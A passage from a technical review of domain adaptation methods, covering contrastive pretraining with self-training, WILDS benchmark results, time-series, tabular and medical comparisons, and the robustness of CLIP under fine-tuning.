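unlabeled examples. For CIFAR-sized images (p = 3,072) with β = 1, d = 128 and only 100 labels, that is about 10^98, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The bound also assumes that equal features imply equal label probabilities in both domains. The example from Zhao and colleagues, in which perfect alignment made every target label wrong, violates this assumption.

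With ResNet models trained from scratch, the method beat source-only training, DANN and CDAN on four of six Office-31 shifts, but it was worse than source-only training on all six Office-Home shifts. Most of these accuracies were below 20%, and no experiment separated the contrastive part from the adversarial part, so the results are weak evidence about whether combining the two is useful.

Pretraining on unlabeled images from a specialized field remains useful, although newer methods are often not contrastive. *ADAPT* (Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu, 2026) trained a network on unlabeled skin images to match the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computed from a less distorted view of the same image. Its features ranked best on average in linear probing, ahead of several alternatives that included supervised ImageNet pretraining and DINOv3, a large general-purpose image model. *DIET-CP*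 (2025) found that continuing to pretrain a general model on a small target dataset helped on images unlike its original training data but sometimes hurt on fine-grained tasks that the model already suited. Both papers measure how well a representation suits a new field, which is an easier test than transferring labels from a source domain to a target domain.

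## Self-training after contrastive pretraining

Self-training can improve accuracy after contrastive pretraining, even though both learn from the same unlabeled target inputs. Garg and colleagues pretrained a network with SwAV and then ran FixMatch from it. The combination averaged 67.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 62.4% for pretraining alone. In their explanation, pretraining produces better features for the target, and self-training corrects how the final classifier uses them.

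### The eight benchmarks

The benchmarks were the four BREEDS tasks, FMoW, VisDA, Office-Home, and a shift from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes its photos from ImageNet. Every network started from random weights so that earlier pretraining on other data would not affect the comparison. Garg and colleagues chose learning rates and regularization by accuracy on held-out source data, and tested the finished models on a fifth of the target data, which no method had trained on.

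The source-only networks also trained with strong augmentation, so augmentation alone does not explain the gains. The CIFAR-10 experiments used SimCLR instead of SwAV because SwAV's small crops don't suit 32-pixel images.

| Target accuracy | Source-only | Self-training | Contrastive pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Non-living-26 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 62.2 |
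| Entity-13 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Entity-30 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| FMoW | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VisDA | 20.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| Office-Home | 9.5 | 10.5 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Average | 48.9 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

Contrastive pretraining followed by self-training was the most accurate method on all eight benchmarks. It beat the better of the two methods used alone by 8.1 points on Living-17 and by 1.8 on CINIC-10. The CINIC-10 gain is below the 3–8% range in the paper's abstract. Repeated runs differed by half a point or less, so even the smallest gain is probably real. The Entity-30 result agrees with the 72.6% that Cai and colleagues got by running FixMatch from a SwAV representation.

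The benefits of self-training and contrastive pretraining overlap more on some benchmarks than on others. On the BREEDS tasks, self-training added 10 to 11 points to a network trained from scratch and 5 to 8 points to a pretrained one, so pretraining had already provided part of the benefit. On FMoW, self-training added only 0.3 points from scratch but 3.5 after pretraining, and on Office-Home it added 1.0 and 4.5 points. On those two datasets, self-training seems to need the pretrained network to be effective.

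The Office-Home accuracies are very low, probably because the dataset is too small to train a large network from scratch. They are useful for comparing the four methods but not for predicting the accuracy a developer would get from a network already pretrained on photos.

### Removing the shift, or the target data

Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison without a distribution shift. They kept the labels for 10% of the source data, used the rest without labels, and tested on held-out source data. Self-training raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 72.7% for networks trained from scratch, but only from 79.3% to 80.1% after contrastive pretraining, because pretraining had already provided most of the gain that self-training could offer.

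The pretrained models had little room to improve on VisDA, where they scored 97.7%, but they had plenty on FMoW, where self-training raised accuracy only from 43.1% to 44.4%. Averaged over the benchmarks, self-training removed about 4% of the pretrained models' errors without a shift and 14% with one.

Pretraining on source inputs alone gave an average target accuracy of 54.1%, which self-training raised to 60.4%. When pretraining also used target inputs, the averages were 62.4% before self-training and 67.6% after. The target inputs therefore help in both stages, even though both stages use the same ones. VisDA accounts for nearly half of the difference after self-training, with 42.7% accuracy when pretraining used only source inputs and 70.1% when it used both. On CINIC-10, target inputs made no difference to the pretrained model's accuracy. On FMoW, pretraining on source inputs alone gave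 53.9%, worse than no pretraining.

### A model with one useful and one misleading signal

To explain these results, Garg and colleagues built a simple artificial task. Each input has several invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in both domains, and d spurious features, which reveal the label only in the source. In the tumor example, the invariant features might describe cell shape and the spurious ones might be 20 measurements of stain color.

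Two numbers summarize everything in an input that matters here. Let u be the position of the invariant features along the direction that separates the classes, and v the sum of the spurious features divided by √d. With a label y of +1 or −1, they are:

- Source: u = my and v = √d · y
- Target: u = my and v = σz, where z is standard normal noise

Here m is the margin, the distance of the invariant signal from zero, and σ is the noise in the spurious features. A classifier that uses only u is always right in both domains. In the main example, m = 0.5, d = 20 and σ = 1, so a positive source input has u = 0.5 and v = 4.47, which makes the misleading signal about nine times as large as the useful one.

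Source-only training gives each signal a weight proportional to its size in the source, so the score is mu + √d · v. For a positive target input, this equals m² + √d · σz, and the classifier is right whenever the score is above zero. Its target accuracy is therefore

Φ(m² / (σ√d)) = Φ(0.056) ≈ 52%

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. More labeled source data would not help, because this calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

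### When self-training collapses

Self-training in this model minimizes the average of e^(−|score|) with the length of the weight vector fixed, as in Chen and colleagues' theory. But their theorem does not apply here, because the starting classifier relies almost entirely on spurious features.

Garg and colleagues proved two results for self-training from the source-only classifier:

- If σ ≥ 1 and m ≤ 1/(2√σ), it ends up using only v, and target accuracy falls to 50%.
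- If m ≥ σ, it ends up using only u, and target accuracy reaches 100%.

The main example lies exactly on the edge of the first condition, and self-training does collapse. A classifier that uses only u gives every target input a score of 0.5 in absolute value, for a loss of e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. One that uses only v has a lower average loss, about 0.52, because the loss falls as predictions become more confident, and v is often far from zero even though it is pure noise.

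The perfect classifier is still a local minimum of the loss, so self-training would reach it from a high enough initial target accuracy, about 92% for these numbers. From any initial accuracy between 50% and 92%, self-training makes the classifier worse.

Neither condition covers cases in between, such as m = 0.75 with σ = 1. In simulations, Garg and colleagues found that self-training switched abruptly from failure to success as m/σ increased, while source-only training and contrastive pretraining improved gradually.

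### How pretraining improves the start

The augmentation in this model multiplies every feature by its own random number between 0 and 1. It treats invariant and spurious features alike, because in practice a developer rarely knows which are which. Pretraining learns new features that change little under augmentation. Over the pooled source and target data, these features must be uncorrelated with each other and have the same average square.

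In the source, u and v are perfectly correlated, so source data alone offer no way to separate them. In the target they vary independently, which makes separation possible. The requirement that all features have the same average square then enlarges the weak signal u. If u weights all the invariant features equally, as the theorem assumes, solving the equations for the main example gives two useful features:

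| Feature | Formula | Value for a positive source input | Value for a positive target input | Target accuracy if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71u + 0.53v | 2.72 | 0.36 + 0.53z | 75% |
| B | 4.88u − 0.59v | −0.20 | 2.44 − 0.59z | over 99.9% |

Feature B separates the target classes almost perfectly, but a classifier trained on source labels barely uses it. In the source, the contributions of u and v to B nearly cancel, so B is close to zero for both classes and the classifier relies on A instead. Its overall weights are 0.93 on u and 1.55 on v, so it depends on the spurious signal v 1.7 times as much as on the useful signal u, down from nine times. Target accuracy rises from 52% to 62%.

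Contrastive pretraining strengthens the invariant signal without removing the spurious one, an effect Garg and colleagues call "feature amplification". The classifier therefore performs better, but still poorly.

Self-training now keeps A and B fixed and adjusts only their weights. In the target data, B forms two tight clusters near +2.44 and −2.44, while A is mostly noise. Moving weight from A to B therefore makes the classifier more confident, and this time it also raises accuracy, to nearly 100%.

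Pretraining helps self-training in two ways in this example. It raises the starting accuracy from 52% to 62%, and by enlarging u it lowers the starting accuracy that self-training needs from about 92% to about 58%. The 62% start exceeds the lower requirement by only about four points, and it would have fallen about 30 points short without the rescaled features.

The model also suggests why self-training adds so little without a shift. If the labeled data come from the target distribution, B predicts the label in them, so the classifier uses B from the beginning.

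### Evidence from linear probes

If this account is right, the two methods should improve different parts of a real network. To check, Garg and colleagues froze each trained network's representation and fitted two linear probes to it. A probe trained on target labels estimates the best accuracy a linear classifier could reach with those features. A probe trained on source labels shows how much of that accuracy is available without target labels.

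Contrastive pretraining raised the ceiling by about 14 points on average across the benchmarks. Self-training barely changed the ceiling but substantially raised the accuracy of the source-trained probe, whether the network was pretrained or trained from scratch. This is the best evidence that the artificial model describes some of what happens in practice.

HaoChen and colleagues use "linear transferability" to mean that a linear classifier trained on source labels accurately predicts target labels. Their theory and that of Shen and colleagues give conditions under which contrastive features have this property. In practice the features have it only partly, as the remaining gap between the probes shows.

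The artificial task also violates the condition from Shen and colleagues, which requires augmentations to link different classes within a domain more strongly than different classes across domains. No augmentation in the task can link the two source classes, because scaling by a positive number never changes the sign of a spurious feature. A source input can, however, resemble a target input of the other class, because spurious features are random in the target. The same could happen with real images if, for example, the background revealed the class in the source and cropping failed to hide it.

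However, the size of the gap depends on the type of classifier. The class-average classifier from HaoChen and colleagues transferred much better than an ordinary linear probe, even without self-training. Self-training may therefore be partly correcting a weakness of ordinary linear probes, which a developer could correct with less computation by changing the classifier.

### Where the explanation may fail

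The proofs assume linear features, unlimited unlabeled data and a spurious signal that becomes pure noise in the target. The amplification theorem also requires that noise to be large. Garg and colleagues found the same pattern with a small nonlinear network when they kept its pretrained features fixed during self-training.

Success also depended on the pretraining settings. The input had five invariant features, and pretraining lost part of the useful signal when it learned fewer than five. When the penalty that keeps features different from one another was too weak, pretraining learned trivial features and did poorly with or without self-training.

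The larger gap between theory and practice is that developers usually let self-training update the whole network, as Garg and colleagues did on the real benchmarks. When they tried this on the artificial task without further precautions, accuracy fell by more than 7 points below that of pretraining alone, because the network memorized confident but wrong pseudo-labels. They then added three elements of FixMatch:

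- a confidence threshold, which favors the target inputs that the invariant signal classifies clearly
- augmentation, which makes wrong pseudo-labels harder to memorize
- continued training on source labels, which keeps the network from forgetting its pretrained features

With all three, self-training after contrastive pretraining beat pretraining alone by more than 20 points. Because all three were added at once, it isn't clear which matters most. It is also unclear whether self-training improves the features themselves. It did so slightly when pretraining was stopped too early, but not when pretraining ran to completion.

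The theory also assumes that the class proportions and the best possible classifier are the same in both domains. The class proportions probably differ in FMoW, and the combination still gained 3.5 points there. But that is one dataset, and a hospital where tumors have become much rarer should probably add the two-part correction from *RLSbench*. If the best classifier itself changes, for example because the hospital defines tumor differently, the theory gives no reason to expect either stage to help.

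### Related results from 2024 to 2026

Pretraining does not always give self-training a better start. On iWildCam, Qu and Xie found almost no benefit from pretraining, so self-training would have begun with nearly the same errors as without it. On astronomy tasks, *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024) reports that self-training beat source-only training but did worse than pretraining, the same ranking as in the averages from Garg and colleagues.

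*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) poses the most serious theoretical challenge. It studies a strong pretrained student that learns from a weaker teacher's pseudo-labels, on data with a minority group in which the spurious feature points to the wrong class. With enough pseudo-labels, the student always outperforms the teacher if the minority group makes up the same share of the labeled and unlabeled data. If the shares differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference, and the student may not improve on the teacher.

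That seems to contradict Garg and colleagues, who found that self-training after pretraining helps most when the two datasets differ. The results may differ because the student in this theory learns from a fixed teacher, whereas the classifier in the Gaussian model updates its own pseudo-labels after every step and can gradually correct its early mistakes. Liu, Dong and Lei's remedy is consistent with this explanation, since it retrains the student on the examples it is most confident about, giving it a second chance to correct the teacher's errors.

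*Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) uses the same order of training within a single run. It adapts sentiment classifiers with a contrastive loss and two alignment losses, and adds pseudo-labels only in the last two of five passes through the data, with a confidence threshold of 0.95. The delay is meant to keep early mistakes from reinforcing themselves. For FinBERT, a language model for financial text, the contrastive loss helped most, raising macro F1 by 0.076, while the adversarial loss appeared to suppress useful information.

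Running two stages also takes more computation, and Garg and colleagues left open whether one training process could provide both benefits. Jiao and colleagues combine two objectives in one stage, gradually adding an adversarial loss while the model learns contrastive features. But their method aligns the domains instead of using pseudo-labels, and it trains the final classifier on frozen features. It therefore has no step that uses target data to correct the classifier's weights, which is how self-training helps in the Gaussian model.

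## How the methods performed on realistic shifts

Much of the evidence for alignment, self-training and contrastive pretraining comes from shifts that researchers constructed, such as new breeds of dog or a move from photos to sketches. Sagawa and colleagues tested these methods on shifts between real hospitals, cameras, countries and users. Most did no better than source-only training, and the only clear successes were on tumor patches and satellite images.

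### The experiment

"Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation" added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets, making most of them between 3 and 13 times as large. It left out code completion, where the data always come with labels, and the genetic treatments task, where unlabeled images are rarely available. The labeled data and metrics did not change, so earlier results remain comparable.

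The unlabeled data came from sources a developer could realistically access. The tumor task used 600,030 patches from the new hospital, separate from the test patches. iWildCam used 819,120 photos from 3,215 extra cameras, none of them target cameras.

Sagawa and colleagues compared seven methods: CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label, FixMatch, Noisy Student, SwAV and masked language modeling, which trains a network to fill in hidden words. For each method and dataset, they tried ten random settings and kept the one that did best on labeled validation data from a third distribution, such as another hospital. They then repeated the training from several random starting points. They ran more than 600 experiments and gave the methods that use unlabeled data about twice as much computation as source-only training.

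Koh and colleagues used the same generous tuning rule, but ten settings are few for a method like DANN, which has a penalty weight and separate learning rates for its parts to tune. SwAV's pretraining stage was not tuned.

### Results on image classification

Every method in this table used strong augmentation except the one in the first row. The last row gives the results of ordinary supervised training with the true labels of the "unlabeled" images, which were available for two of the datasets.

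| Target performance | Tumor patches, accuracy | FMoW, worst-region accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, no augmentation | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Source-only | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
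| True labels | – | 58.7 | 44.0 |

SwAV almost closed the accuracy gap on the tumor task, with 92.3% at the training hospitals and 91.4% at the new one. Its results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points compared with 7.4 for source-only training. This matters to a hospital that will deploy a single model.

On the same task, DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch scored 11 to 14 points lower than source-only training. CORAL scored 4 points lower, but that difference is less certain because the runs varied so much.

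The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Augmentation alone raised source-only accuracy by 11 points, about as much as Koh and colleagues gained by labeling one of the new hospital's ten slides. Compared with a baseline without augmentation, Noisy Student would seem to add 16 points instead of 5, and FixMatch would seem harmless.

The gains on FMoW were small. Noisy Student added 3.0 points, about an eighth of the 23.9-point gain from using true labels for the same images. SwAV's gain of 1.5 points is no larger than the standard deviation across source-only runs. On iWildCam, no method beat source-only training.

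### Results on other tasks

The other five datasets were worse for the methods:

| Task | Metric | Source-only | Best method with unlabeled data | Worst method with unlabeled data | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth from satellite images | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) | 0.30 (FixMatch) | – |
| Finding wheat heads | Average accuracy over domains | 50.5 | 49.3 (Noisy Student) | 42.7 (Pseudo-Label) | – |
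| Activity of molecules | Average precision | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | 19.7 (Pseudo-Label) | – |
| Toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) | 65.7 (masked language modeling) | 69.4 |
| Amazon reviews | 10th-percentile user accuracy | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modeling) | 52.3 (Pseudo-Label) | 56.4 |

The only score above source-only training is Pseudo-Label's 66.9 on toxic comments, and that difference is well within the variation between runs. Several of the best scores are also statistically tied with source-only training, so a careful choice of method would often have avoided a drop in performance. A poor choice could lower the score sharply, as on molecules, where Pseudo-Label reduced average precision by almost a third.

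Some of these tests suited the methods poorly. Predicting wealth is a regression task, in which the answer is a number, so self-training with definite class labels is hard to apply. But SwAV's pretraining doesn't depend on the type of answer, and it didn't help on the wealth task either.

### Why most of the methods failed

Sagawa and colleagues suggest several reasons, and each fits only some of the results.

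Noisy Student and SwAV, the two successful methods, rely on augmentations developed for photos. Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation for text or molecules, or for wheat, where cropping or moving an image would change the correct positions of the bounding boxes. They therefore tested Noisy Student on wheat and molecules without the image noise that provides much of its benefit, so its failure there is weak evidence about the full method.

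This can't be the whole explanation, because FixMatch used strong augmentation on the tumor task and still did badly, and every method used it on iWildCam. The iWildCam augmentations may have been the wrong kind, since Qu and Xie later improved the results there by pasting animals onto backgrounds from other cameras.

Renewing pseudo-labels too early may hurt performance. FixMatch and Pseudo-Label renew them in every batch from the start, whereas Noisy Student renews them only after a teacher is fully trained. Noisy Student beat FixMatch by 15.7 points on tumor patches and 5.7 on FMoW. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also differ in other ways, such as Noisy Student's added dropout and lack of a confidence threshold.

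FixMatch did not help the tumor network or the FMoW network. The tumor network started from random weights, so its first predictions were close to guesses, which could have made its early pseudo-labels especially harmful. But the FMoW network started from ImageNet weights, so a bad starting model probably doesn't explain both results.

The lack of unlabeled target data might explain the failure on iWildCam, where all the unlabeled photos came from other cameras. It doesn't explain the failures on the wealth, wheat, molecule and Amazon review datasets, where the methods did have target inputs. Adding the true labels for the iWildCam photos from other cameras raised macro F1 from 32.2 to 44.0, so those photos did contain plenty of useful information.

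A problem that may matter more for self-training is that about 13% of the iWildCam photos (108,452) show species missing from the labeled training and test sets. Every pseudo-label for such a photo is wrong, however good the teacher. The run with true labels left these photos out, so it also had cleaner data than the methods it was compared with.

The metrics for the two text datasets measure performance on the worst group. Training with true labels for all the unlabeled text raised these scores by only 2.8 points on comments and 2.2 on reviews. Perfect pseudo-labels would have added about the same, so these datasets are a weak test of adaptation. The language model had also already been pretrained on fairly similar text, which left less for further pretraining to add.

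The metric doesn't explain the small gains on FMoW. That dataset also scores the worst region, but true labels added almost 24 points.

### The same code on photos and sketches

A bug in the code could have caused many of these failures. To check, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on DomainNet, with photos as the source and sketches as the target. Source-only training reached 35.9% accuracy, and every method except CORAL did better. FixMatch scored highest at 50.2%, followed by Noisy Student at 39.7% and DANN at 39.4%.

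FixMatch raised accuracy by 14 points on DomainNet's sketches but lowered it by 11 on tumor patches from a new hospital. A developer who chose a method by its DomainNet score would therefore have picked one of the worst for that hospital.

The two experiments used different tuning rules. Following common practice, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the DomainNet models on labeled target images, which a real deployment would not have. This probably inflated the scores, but it doesn't explain FixMatch's lead, since Noisy Student and DANN were tuned the same way and gained only about 4 points. FixMatch's lead is also evidence against early pseudo-labels as a general explanation, because FixMatch renews its pseudo-labels in every batch.

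### Later comparisons on time series

These experiments date from 2021 and used networks that are small by current standards. Later researchers have compared adaptation methods on other kinds of data and taken more care to keep the conditions equal. *UDA-Bench* (2024) points out that the source-only baseline involves no adaptation, so it should be the same for every method. Its framework fixes the training algorithm, initial weights and batch size so that the effects of these choices aren't mistaken for differences between methods.

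*Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Del Grosso and colleagues, 2023) tested eight adaptation methods on 12 datasets, including heart recordings, sleep stages and machine vibrations. Each method got the same amount of computation for tuning, and four of them used Inception, the same network as the source-only baseline.

| Average target accuracy | Tuned on source labels | Tuned on target labels |
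|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 60 | 70 |
| Raincoat with Inception | 68 | 77 |
| DANN with Inception | 67 | 75 |
| CoTMix | 57 | 66 |
| VRADA | 50 | 52 |
| Trained on the target | 90 | 90 |

The best method, Raincoat, aligns features computed from both the signal and its frequencies. It gained 8 points under the realistic tuning rule. Tuning on target labels raised source-only accuracy by 10 points, more than any method gained from adaptation. Comparing a method tuned on target labels with a baseline tuned on source labels could show a gain of 17 points, about twice the real one.

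Three of the eight methods did worse than source-only training. One of them, VRADA, uses a recurrent network, a type that tends to do poorly at classification, so adaptation may not be the cause. The other two, CoTMix and a version of it that uses Inception, create new examples by mixing a source series with a target series. Without target labels, they can mix two different classes. This supports the concern that an augmentation technique invented for a new type of data can easily change the label.

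The choice of network seems to have mattered less than the choice of method. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found no significant difference between Inception and the other convolutional networks. This may not hold in harder settings, since *Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (2025) reports that two methods, PPOT and DANCE, depended heavily on the network. *ADATIME* (2022), an earlier comparison over 50 shifts, found that with careful tuning, methods designed for images were competitive with those designed for time series.

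### Later comparisons on text, tables and brain signals

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 simpler methods on 51 shifts from eight datasets. Most of these methods work on fixed features, such as the output of a pretrained image or language model, and don't train a deep network. For each dataset, most methods used the same classifier, chosen using source data. Lalou and colleagues tuned each method with a rule that needs no target labels, but they used target accuracy to choose the rule for each method, so the scores are slightly optimistic.

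The table compares three of the methods. KLIEP reweights source examples. LinOT applies a linear map that gives the source features the same mean and covariance as the target features. ClassRegOT uses a more flexible map that moves source examples toward similar target examples and is designed to keep the classes apart.

| Target accuracy | Source-only | KLIEP | LinOT | ClassRegOT | Trained on the target |
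|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 65 | 65 | 66 | – | 89 |
| Office-Home | 56 | 56 | 57 | 53 | 80 |
| Handwritten digits | 54 | 54 | 64 | 62 | 96 |
| Newsgroup posts | 59 | 60 | 82 | 97 | 100 |
| Amazon reviews | 70 | 69 | 70 | 68 | 73 |
| Mushrooms (table) | 72 | 72 | 76 | 82 | 100 |
| Phishing sites (table) | 91 | 91 | 91 | 89 | 97 |
| Brain signals | 55 | 55 | 61 | 52 | 64 |

Reweighting made almost no difference on the realistic shifts. Lalou and colleagues suspect that the source and target data often didn't overlap, in which case tuning tends to select nearly equal weights. On simulated covariate shift, reweighting helped significantly with a linear classifier but very little with a more flexible one.

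LinOT had the best average rank and never fell below source-only training on these datasets. ClassRegOT did much better on newsgroup posts and mushrooms but worse than source-only training on four other datasets. A simple linear correction is therefore the safer choice when a developer doesn't know what kind of shift to expect. Flexible maps also did badly on simulated label shift, for the same reason as DANN.

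This weakness matters especially for tabular data. *AdapTable* (2024) reports that on TableShift, a benchmark of 15 tabular tasks, the loss of accuracy correlates strongly with the change in class proportions.

Lalou and colleagues also tested deep methods on four of the datasets. DANN raised accuracy from 85% to 90% on digits and by 1 or 2 points on the two Office datasets, but lowered it from 54% to 41% on brain signals. That dataset has only 288 examples per domain, which is very few for adversarial training. Even a deep network trained on target labels reached only 56% on brain signals, compared with 61% for LinOT.

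### A comparison on medical images

In the largest recent comparison, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained more than 80,000 models with ten adaptation methods and tested them on 11 shifts between datasets of brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images. They used the same network for every method within each type of image. Unlike their earlier study of MRI and X-ray shifts, this one includes a source-only baseline.

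When they used target labels to pick the best saved model from each method, the average adaptation method beat source-only training on ten of the 11 shifts. The advantage is less clear without those labels. On one shift between two sets of brain scans, where the task is to detect Alzheimer's disease, the results were:

| Rule for picking a saved model | Source-only | Average of nine adaptation methods | Range of the nine |
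|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 88.2 | 89.7 | 87.4–92.1 |
| InfoMax (no target labels) | 84.2 | 84.0 | 76.2–89.5 |
| DEV-N (no target labels) | 80.9 | 82.8 | 79.0–87.6 |

Whether adaptation helped on average depended on the rule for picking models, and the differences between methods were far larger than the average benefit. This is a single shift, but it shows why a comparison that uses target labels to pick models can overstate the benefit of adaptation.

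The best saved model from any method scored 93.2% on this shift, higher than the 90.9% from training on target labels. The 93.2% is probably too high, because Xiong and colleagues picked that model from more than 1,000 candidates using the same scans they used to measure its accuracy, and the whole target dataset has only 391 scans.

### Which of the 2021 conclusions still hold

A method's success on one shift doesn't predict its success on another. DANN's results differ as sharply between digits and brain signals as FixMatch's did between sketches and tumor patches. True labels also improve accuracy far more than unlabeled inputs do. Training on labeled target data would have added 30 points to source-only accuracy in the time-series comparison and an average of 22 points in *SKADA-Bench*. Raincoat and LinOT, respectively, recovered only about a quarter of those gains.

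Adaptation now seems to work on more than just images. LinOT gained 23 points on newsgroup posts and 6 on brain signals without any augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues studied different shifts and measured accuracy on the worst-served users and groups, so these results don't show that LinOT would have helped there. LinOT made no difference on Amazon reviews, where even training on the target added only 3 points.

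Later experiments by Garg and colleagues also weaken the case against updating pseudo-labels in every batch. FixMatch helped more on FMoW when the model had been pretrained with SwAV than when it was trained from scratch, and it did best on images in *RLSbench* once they had corrected for class proportions. FixMatch's failures in 2021 may therefore have had more to do with the model's initial weights and the class proportions than with how often it updated its labels.

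## Large pretrained models and the remaining value of target data

The image networks in the 2021 WILDS comparison started from ImageNet weights or random weights. Developers can now start from models pretrained on far larger and more varied image collections. Such models lose little accuracy on tumor patches from new hospitals but still lose a lot on satellite images from later years. It is less clear how much unlabeled target data improve their accuracy, because few experiments isolate that effect.

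### Why CLIP loses less accuracy than earlier models

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. Contrastive training on captioned web images moves each image's features toward those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. This lets CLIP classify images without any labeled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a deer", and CLIP picks the class whose caption features are most similar to the image's features.

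"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" tested CLIP on seven datasets with natural distribution shifts from ImageNet. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets by up to 75%.

There are three possible explanations. CLIP might be more accurate on everything, its training data might include images very similar to the test images, or its features might be more general.

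The CLIP models were well above the usual line relating source and target accuracy. Higher accuracy on everything would only have moved them up along that line. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a comparison between CLIP and a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy. The ResNet got worse as the test data became less like ImageNet, while CLIP remained fairly accurate. However, zero-shot CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, so ImageNet isn't its source distribution. Part of the reason its accuracy drops so little may be that it lacks the advantage on ImageNet that other models get from training on it.

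Overlap with the test data is harder to rule out, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether overlap explains CLIP's robustness by removing training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's images do. Models trained on the remaining data lost little accuracy and still generalized far better than ImageNet-trained models with matching performance, so near-copies of the test images explain little of the robustness.

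The variety of the training data seems to matter most for robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution does not change effective robustness. According to *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), the same research found that CLIP's robustness came mainly from diverse pretraining data and not from language supervision or the contrastive loss.

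This favors the explanation that CLIP's features are more general, but it doesn't fully rule out overlap as an explanation. Removing the closest matches to a test set of sketches still leaves many others in the training data, and sketches are hardly a new domain for a model trained on thousands of them. We should therefore expect CLIP to do less well on images that are rare on the web.

Results on two WILDS datasets fit this expectation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a zero-shot CLIP model had a macro F1 of 8.7 on iWildCam's in-distribution photos and 11.0 on photos from new cameras. The score did not drop at new cameras, but both scores are too low for the model to be of much use.

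### Why fine-tuning can lose robustness

To do well on such tasks, the model needs labeled source data to train a linear probe or fine-tune the whole network. Fine-tuning usually gives higher source accuracy than a linear probe, but *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that it can give lower target accuracy when the shift is large. Fine-tuning changes the features of source inputs more than those of target inputs, so the final layer adjusts to features that the target inputs don't have.

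A tiny network shows how this happens. Suppose its score is vb for source inputs and vc for target inputs, where b and c are pretrained feature weights and v is the final layer's weight. Pretraining has set b = c = 1, and the correct score is 1 in both domains. A linear probe learns v = 1, which gives the correct score in both.

Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b together to reduce the source error (1 − vb)². If the steps are very small, b² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, so training ends at b ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The source score is then 1, but the target score is only 0.79, because no source example changed c. Starting from v = 3 is worse because v ends at about 2.85, so the target score is almost three times its correct value. In a network with many features, such errors can change which class gets the highest score.

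The paper's remedy, LP-FT, trains the final layer first and then fine-tunes the whole network. In the tiny network, v is already 1 when fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left to distort b. In a real network some error remains, so the features still change, but less than with fine-tuning alone.

Another remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models:

θ = (1 − α) θ_zero-shot + α θ_fine-tuned

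Morelli and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning on ImageNet moves CLIP's representation, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two representations differ only by rotation and scale. The fine-tuned model scored 0.40 against the zero-shot model, and the averaged model scored 0.83. They also tested two penalties on changes to the representation during fine-tuning. The first penalizes the squared change in the features. The second, SAE-FT, splits the representation into many interpretable features and penalizes the use of those that were inactive in the original model.

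| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on four shifted versions | iWildCam, new cameras, macro F1 | FMoW, worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 59.1 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| Averaged weights | 81.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 42.1 |
| Squared penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 34.7 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 42.8 |

On ImageNet, fine-tuning added 13 points of source accuracy and slightly lowered average accuracy under shift. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights kept the source gain and added 5 points under shift. On iWildCam, averaging lowered the score even with the best α, presumably because the zero-shot model has little worth preserving there. The simple penalty did almost as well as SAE-FT except on iWildCam, where SAE-FT led by 3.4 points, about twice the standard deviation between its runs.

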